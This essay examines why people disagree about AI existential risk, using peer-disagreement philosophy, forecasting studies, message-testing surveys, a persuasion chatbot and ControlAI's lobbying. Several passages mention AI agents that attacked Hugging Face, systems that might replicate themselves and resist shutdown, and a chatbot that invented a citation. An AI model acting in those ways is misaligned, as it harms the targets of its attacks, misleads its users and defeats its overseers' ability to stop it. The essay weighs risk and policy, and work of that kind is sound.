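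If two people keep disagreeing about AI when each knows the other's estimate, at least one of Aumann's assumptions has failed. Participants in FRI's study could see one another's forecasts, so the assumption they came closest to meeting was common knowledge of the estimates. They lacked common knowledge of rationality, because each side could suspect the other of misplaced trust in theory or in precedent.

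The assumption of identical priors fails most clearly, and Bostrom and colleagues also single it out as a problem. The two groups in FRI's study began from different historical precedents. Suppose a concerned person who puts the danger at 25 per cent and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1 per cent see evidence that they agree is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The concerned person rises to 40 per cent and the sceptic to 0.2 per cent, but the concerned person's odds are still 333 times the sceptic's. No amount of evidence that they interpret identically will change that ratio, although enough of it would eventually bring both of them close to certainty.

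Christensen argues against calling both starting points reasonable and leaving the disagreement there. In his example, two doctors have studied the same patient and favor different theories of the illness. One theory is simpler, the other fits the data a little better, and the doctors disagree because they weigh simplicity and fit differently. If the first doctor's theory is right, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't admit that the colleague's opposite conclusion is just as well supported and still order the treatment. The doctor should either argue that the colleague weighs simplicity and fit wrongly or become less confident.

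Kelly is more permissive because he doubts that any body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence. Two reasonable people may therefore differ a little without either having to change their estimate. Estimates of 5 and 8 per cent could both be reasonable on this view, but it's much harder to believe that the same evidence reasonably supports both 0.1 and 25 per cent.

### Choosing between experts

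An official who has to decide which experts to believe is usually not their peer on this subject. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between rival experts. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give and how well they answer each other, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified third parties think of them (as shown by degrees and posts, for example), their interests and biases, and their track records.

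Nearly all the ways a novice can judge between experts are hard to apply to AI risk. A novice who can't judge the arguments can still notice which expert answers the other's objections and which repeats the original claim, but quick answers may only show practice at debating. Agreement among other experts counts only to the extent that they formed their views independently. Experts on both sides have motives that could bias them. No degree qualifies anyone to predict how a superintelligence would behave, and it takes some expertise to know which existing qualifications are most relevant.

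Track records are the most promising way for a novice to judge experts, because a novice can check them without following the reasoning. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI progress but more wrong about climate technology. The AI result is a reason to listen to the experts about how quickly AI will improve. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and a correct prediction would be confirmed too late for anyone to use it.

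Different parts of the argument call for different experts. Whether developers can instil the goals they want is a question about training, which machine-learning researchers know best. Whether an AI system could overcome armies, banks and governments is largely a question about those institutions, and training neural networks is little preparation for answering it. Superforecasters may be good at noticing when the argument as a whole requires too many things to happen by a certain date. An official would learn more by consulting each group on the part it understands than by averaging everyone's P(doom).

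Goldman's evidence, used this way, gives a novice no good reason to adopt either extreme. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10 per cent, which covers more than misalignment, is far from both MIRI's figure and the FRI sceptics' figure.

### Arguments that hardly ever persuade

Believers can also reply that arguments of this kind hardly ever produce agreement, as van Inwagen concluded when he applied his own standard of success. David Chalmers argues in "Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?" (2015) that philosophers have not converged on the truth about most of their big questions, although they have made progress in other ways. Nathan Ballantyne observes in "Knockdown Arguments" (2014) that philosophers nevertheless often write as if their own arguments were decisive, and asks whether any philosophical arguments are. The usual candidate is Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, which convinced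 most philosophers that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

If good philosophical arguments nearly always fail to produce agreement, one more failure is very weak evidence against an argument. Suppose that sound arguments fail 97 per cent of the time and unsound ones 99 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98, and a believer who was 50 per cent confident that the argument was sound should drop only to 49.5 per cent.

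However, this defence also gives believers a reason to trust the alignment argument less. On many big questions, able philosophers have produced ingenious arguments on both sides. Where there are as many arguments for a claim as against it, at most half of them can have true conclusions, and where five theories compete, each with one argument in its favour, at most one argument in five can. A philosophical argument is therefore less likely to be right than it seems to the people who find it compelling. If believers excuse the alignment argument's failure by comparing it to philosophy, they should also trust it about as much as they trust a typical philosophical argument. Someone who reached 50 per cent mostly because the reasoning seemed compelling might have to drop to 20 before even considering the sceptics' resistance, which would then hardly lower the figure further.

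Christensen quotes van Inwagen's reply to worries of this sort. A philosopher who won't hold a view that equally qualified colleagues reject will end up with almost no views, and van Inwagen knows of no philosopher who lives like that. This may show that holding such views is permissible, but not that anyone should be 90 per cent confident in them.

The comparison with philosophy also only partly holds. The orthogonality thesis is a philosophical claim, but whether trained systems seek power is an empirical question, and people come to agree on those once the evidence is good enough. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift. Most geologists rejected the idea for decades, then accepted it in the 1960s after studies of the sea floor. Their earlier rejection was poor evidence against him, because the decisive data didn't exist yet. Believers in AI risk can take some comfort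 from this example, but people remember Wegener because he turned out to be right, and they have mostly forgotten the many wrong theories that experts also rejected for decades.

### Failing to move people with good track records

A commenter on the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues argued that superforecasters' doubts deserve special weight. He is a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament but not the 2023 study. He wrote that when a complicated argument about the future fails to persuade smart people with good predictive records, that is "an extremely strong signal" that it can't overcome the general presumption against such arguments. He also argued that believers have more reason to be biased, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1 to 2 per cent.

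He argued that if careful people with no stake in an argument find it much weaker than its supporters do, the supporters should trust it less. He made a possible exception for arguments that depend on technical knowledge the forecasters lack. He didn't think the forecasters' figure of about one in a thousand was necessarily accurate.

Other commenters made two main replies. One was that superforecasters earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several of the concerned participants had records as good or better. The other was that FRI had chosen these forecasters because they were sceptical. Choosing people who have already resisted an argument raises the resistance rate and weakens the evidence. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical group thought their resistance still meant something, because it is easy to imagine sceptics who start with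 low estimates, find holes in their early thinking and raise their estimates by a few points.

The original commenter accepted the point about selection but cited the 2022 tournament, where FRI had not chosen superforecasters for their views on AI and most of them hadn't changed their minds either. That is a good answer because those forecasters were fairly typical, although they gave the argument much less attention than the hand-picked group did in 2023. Each study therefore makes up for a weakness in the other.

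Forecasters do well when they can find a suitable class of past events, and both groups in the 2023 study accepted that this is difficult for AI. If superforecasters' skill lies mainly in choosing and adjusting base rates, their record may not carry over to an unprecedented event where people disagree about which base rate applies. FRI found that short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk. This leaves the matter unsettled, but it doesn't support the idea that better forecasters see less danger.

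A failure to persuade sceptics is probably not an "extremely strong" signal that a conclusion is false, if that means a likelihood ratio of one-tenth or less. For the ratio to be that low, sceptics could reject a true conclusion no more than 10 per cent of the time, even if they always rejected false ones. A sound argument would therefore have to persuade a group of superforecasters at least nine times in ten. That is doubtful, because their underestimates of AI progress in the 2022 tournament show that good forecasters can be slow to accept a true claim about AI.

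A resistance rate of 50 to 80 per cent seems more reasonable. Because superforecasters share a method, their resistance should count as not much more than one observation. That makes it a moderate signal, which would take a believer from 50 per cent to somewhere between 36 and 47. Much of the force of the commenter's claim comes from his presumption that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. If only one such argument in 20 is right, a believer should start at 5 per cent, and the forecasters' resistance, with a likelihood ratio of two-thirds, lowers that only to 3.4.

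The presumption is sensible for long arguments, but some arguments about alignment are short. The commenter was more moved by the simple thought that if we create agents more powerful than ourselves, they could end up dominant. He compared this, with reservations, to the history of empires.

A believer can also adjust premises individually, since superforecasters were more sceptical than Carlsmith only about his last three. If Carlsmith multiplied the odds of only his disempowerment premise by two-thirds, its probability would fall from 40 per cent to 31, and his overall estimate would fall from about 5 per cent to 4. To be consistent, he should also raise his probabilities for the premises that the forecasters found more likely than he did.

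### When sceptics fail to persuade believers

The same rule applies to sceptics, since many informed people have heard their arguments and stayed worried. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of danger at 0.1 per cent, and an informed believer is 1.5 times as likely to stay worried if the danger is real as if it is not. One such believer should raise the sceptic's odds of danger by half, which brings the estimate to 0.15 per cent. Ten independent believers would raise it to about 5.5 per cent, but ten who all share one reason would leave it not far above 0.15 per cent.

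Sceptics also have reasons to expect worried people to resist their arguments. People who made AI risk their career might stay worried whatever the truth was, and continued worry in a community selected for belief in the danger is weaker evidence than it would be in a random group. The concerned participants in FRI's study also gave the sceptics' case a less thorough hearing. These explanations apply much less to the AI researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. AI Impacts did not choose them for their worries, and many have presumably heard that the danger is overblown.

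An extremely low estimate is especially hard to maintain if other people's opinions count for anything. Thorstad's figure for Carlsmith's argument was 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. If he gave Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right, his own would have to be at least 0.05 per cent, 2,500 times higher. Very high estimates are also hard to maintain, though it takes more doubt to move them. Someone at 95 per cent who gives Carlsmith's figure a one in five chance of being right has to come down to about 77 per cent.

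## What to say and do while people still disagree

A believer who has adjusted their estimate for other people's doubts still has to decide how to respond to the doubters. They can improve the argument, explain it better, gather evidence, change the message or drop the conclusion. Which of these makes sense depends on why the argument failed to persuade.

If listeners found a real gap, the argument needs improving. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises, for example, would need a better account of how AI systems could disempower nearly everyone. A better explanation helps when listeners have misunderstood the argument, or when it starts too far from what they already believe. A newcomer who has to accept exotic nanotechnology in the first paragraph may stop reading. An easier starting point is that a machine could work faster than people, remember more and plan better.

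The sceptics in FRI's 2023 study understood the case for AI risk and wanted demonstrations, so people who test AI systems can probably do more to change their minds than people who write about AI. People who accept the case can also become less confident in it without rejecting it entirely. Someone whose estimate of the risk falls from 50 to 40 per cent will probably go on doing the same things, but someone whose estimate falls to 0.1 per cent should stop asking for measures that only make sense if the risk is high.

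Campaigners have also tried changing the message, and some have measured the results.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans and published the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. It tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

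Jobs scored highest overall, followed by children, and existential risk came last. But people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six, so the abstract's claim that it did worst across all demographics is too strong.

Forcing people to choose stops them from rating everything highly, but it produces only relative scores. Someone who found all 18 messages alarming would still have to pick some as the least compelling, so a theme can rank last and still move people. Seismic also didn't record whether anyone signed a petition or changed their estimate of the risk. In its focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a problem for a campaign that hopes to mobilise people around jobs.

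Each theme's score also depends on only three sentences. One sentence, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the mental health theme's overall score. Different sentences about extinction might also have scored better.

Seismic and its co-authors explain the result with general findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. A simpler explanation is that many participants thought extinction was unlikely. The researchers believe the danger is real, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. But they did want a message that would mobilise people, and they used the results to recommend a campaign strategy.

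In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tried a different change. It ran dial tests with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part. In July the script used warnings of a catastrophe from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and Engagious reports that future dangers no longer seemed implausible to them.

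This fits the sceptical forecasters' request for demonstrations, but Engagious doesn't name a client or say how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it added an admission that the dangers sound like Hollywood. Either change could have made the script more convincing. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI, but by its own account that script's arguments were weak, so the test doesn't show how the warnings would do against a stronger case for optimism.

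### What a change of message costs

A campaign about jobs may win more support than one about extinction, but campaigners can't treat that support as evidence about whether the extinction argument is sound. A voter who backs AI testing to protect children, for example, would back it just as readily if AI could never threaten humanity.

The campaign may also win the wrong policies. Retraining grants help people who lose their jobs, and age limits protect children, but neither would stop an AI system from taking power. Seismic and its co-authors hope that if governments introduce safety tests, independent audits and legal liability because chatbots have encouraged suicides, they could later use the same rules against catastrophic risks. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, since separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda. They concede that a campaign could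 just as easily stall at parental controls and warning labels.

A person who worries about both jobs and extinction can honestly talk about whichever concerns the listener. It becomes dishonest if the speaker doesn't care about the harm they describe, or hides the reason they want the policy. One check is whether the speaker would mind if each audience heard what they tell the others. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, gives similar advice: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat."

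Campaigners who say openly that they are trying to persuade people may lose less influence than they fear. In one of the conspiracy experiments in *Just the Facts*, the researchers told participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. Belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by about 9 points, which was not detectably less than usual. Among the variations they tried, only telling the AI to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments clearly weakened the effect.

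### A chatbot that argues for AI risk

MikhailSamin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, presented a chatbot that answers objections to the claim that AI is likely to kill everyone. ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing someone of existential risk.) The chatbot asks users to rate how helpful its answer was, from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". At the time of the post, its 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46, apparently out of 10.

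These ratings are very weak evidence that the chatbot changes minds. The scale mixes up helpfulness with persuasiveness, and everyone who rated the chatbot had chosen to use it and to rate it. One person gave it zero because they were already convinced, while some AI safety researchers rated it well, although it presumably hadn't changed their minds. MikhailSamin acknowledges these problems. The post also asks for funding, and the project's fundraising page, AIGSI × AISGF, claims that its side wins whenever both sides can present their arguments. Neither side won the other over in FRI's 2023 study, which counts against that claim.

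One reader reported that the chatbot had cited a real paper for a figure and a passage that were not in it. MikhailSamin replied that the site warns users about invented links, and that most conversations are about the arguments, not surveys. Another reader asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. MikhailSamin answered that the method depends on being right. But MikhailSamin also keeps the chatbot's instructions private in case someone adapts them to argue for anything, a precaution that makes sense only if the method might also work for false claims.

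*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used a model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. In another experiment, the ordinary version of the model was also about equally persuasive in both directions. Participants in both experiments thought the arguments for the theories were better than the arguments against them.

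So if a chatbot raises people's estimates of AI risk by 12 points, a believer has learned almost nothing about whether the risk is real. The result would be better evidence if the chatbot had to be accurate. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11 points when arguing against them, but raised it by only about 4.5 when arguing for them. Even so, people moved towards false theories after hearing mostly true claims.

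This rule would be harder to enforce for AI risk, because a fact-checker can look up whether a paper contains a certain figure but not whether a future system will seek power. The chatbot's makers could build a second chatbot to argue for the sceptics under the same rule, and publish both sets of results.

Inaccurate persuasion can also backfire. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the model argued for a theory to some participants. The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and had it correct its false claims. Their belief in the theory ended up about 6 points lower than before the experiment. Someone who becomes worried about AI because of a citation, then checks it and finds it was invented, may likewise end up more sceptical than they started.

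### Briefing legislators

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, takes its case directly to politicians. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians or their staff. ControlAI asks the politicians to sign a statement that mentions extinction. Staffers and MPs who saw it early on predicted that nobody would sign a text with that word, but ControlAI kept the word.

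lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures had signed by 5 May 2026. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. A year earlier, ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reported a share of one in three.

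These figures all come from ControlAI or people close to it. lgonza declares a conflict of interest, as a member of a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) also gives a success rate of about one in two, and ends with an appeal to donors. Outsiders can see who has publicly supported the statement, but they can't check how many politicians heard the briefing and declined.

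The success rate also leaves out politicians who never agreed to a meeting, who are probably less open to the message. lgonza calculates that about 8.9 per cent of all UK parliamentarians have signed. Some of them signed without a briefing. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, which would yield only about 80 signatures at a rate of 48.5 per cent.

Politicians can sign the statement without believing the central argument. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It then claims that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, so a politician who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand could sign without hesitation.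 The signatures show that politicians will put their names to a text containing the word "extinction", but not that the alignment argument has persuaded them or that they support banning superintelligence, ControlAI's ultimate goal.

García Martínez reports that signatures became easier to get after the first 40 or 50, because supporters introduced their colleagues and other politicians saw people they trusted taking part. She also credits deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. The later signatures help the campaign, but they are weaker evidence because they don't reflect independent judgements. In the United States, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face. ControlAI had already briefed more than 90 congressional offices, but the attack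 would probably have attracted attention anyway.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest. It gained about 94 signatories a year, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45. But lgonza chose the comparisons, and the campaigns asked for different things. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign ended with a new climate law, which is a better measure of success than signatures. ControlAI has drafted a bill against superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it in Parliament. As Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out, however, bills of this kind very rarely become law.

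### Acting without an agreed probability

People can agree on a policy without agreeing about the danger. In Engagious's July tests, participants supported six measures, including government testing, compulsory incident reporting and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Most of the researchers and engineers in Field's survey likewise thought concern about catastrophic risks was justified, including some who thought the risks were overstated.

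Even a sceptic's probability can justify some action. At the end of FRI's 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 0.12 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. If the catastrophe meant everyone's death, the expected loss among 8 billion people would be

0.0012 × 8,000,000,000 = 9.6 million lives.

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Nobody expects exactly 9.6 million people to die, but the figure makes it possible to compare an unlikely disaster with smaller, more certain ones. By this measure, cutting the sceptic's risk by a tenth is worth as much as saving 960,000 lives for certain. (FRI's definition also included some disasters with survivors, so the real figure would be somewhat lower.)

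Whether a precaution is worth taking also depends on its cost. It breaks even when the probability of catastrophe equals

cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × 8 billion lives × value of a life).

Suppose a government values a life at $1 million, and compulsory incident reporting would cost $1 billion and remove 1 per cent of the risk. Reporting is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.001 per cent, so the median sceptic should support it, as should the median concerned participant, who puts the chance at 20 per cent. Suppose also that a long ban on advanced AI would cost $10 trillion and remove half the risk. The ban is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.25 per cent, so the concerned participant should support it and the sceptic should oppose it. These costs and benefits are invented, but they illustrate how people who disagree about the danger can agree on cheap precautions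 while disagreeing about expensive ones.

This kind of calculation needs care because tiny probabilities are unreliable. The sceptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 2 per cent, which gives expected losses of between 8,000 and 160 million lives. Nobody has measured how much any precaution would reduce the risk, and some could increase it, for instance by slowing careful developers while careless ones carry on. It's better to calculate with a range of probabilities and favour measures that are worthwhile across most of it. With the invented figures, incident reporting is worthwhile except near the bottom of the sceptics' range.

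Precautions can lead to deaths as well as cost money. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a ten-year delay would mean 10 million more deaths. That is more than the 9.6 million lives that a sceptic who puts the risk of human extinction at 0.12 per cent could expect to save, even if the delay removed the risk completely. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent would expect such a delay to save 1.6 billion lives, and so would think it well worth the deaths it caused.

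The same reasoning could justify many other demands. Anyone can describe a way for everybody to die, give it a 0.12 per cent chance and claim 9.6 million expected deaths. If they count all the people who might ever be born, even a one-in-a-billion chance produces an enormous number of expected deaths. Counting only people alive today and asking where the probability came from both limit this problem. The 0.12 per cent figure came from people who had studied the case for weeks and found it mostly unconvincing, which makes it harder to dismiss than an advocate's guess. But the figure doesn't show that money spent on AI would save more lives than money spent on preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

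The two sides could also agree now on what to do later. For example, they could commit to a measure costing $100 billion if an evaluator finds by 2030 that an AI system can replicate itself and resist shutdown, as in FRI's question about METR. The median sceptic put the chance of that finding at 1 per cent, which gives the commitment an expected cost of $1 billion. The concerned participants, who thought the finding much more likely, would get protection in the situation that worries them most. But evaluators might miss the abilities or find them too late, just as OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

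### Who has to be convinced

When an argument fails to persuade people, how much that matters depends on whether a plan needs their agreement. Andrea's plan for ControlAI needs a large group of countries to take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war, because Andrea thinks governments that aren't truly convinced of the danger won't make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence. Those governments would have to believe something close to the central alignment argument, so support from politicians who merely favour regulation would not be enough.

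A voluntary pause needs nearly all developers to agree, since one unconvinced company can go ahead alone. A national law needs the support of a majority of legislators. It then applies to developers whatever they believe, although it can't bind companies abroad.

Other plans need far less agreement. A company that hosts AI models can strengthen its defences against runaway agents without any opinion about extinction, because it has already seen what such agents can do. A few funders who are already worried can pay for research into better ways to control AI systems. Developers will probably adopt those methods for commercial reasons if they also make products more reliable, but somebody will have to persuade the developers or pass a law if the methods make products slower or more expensive.
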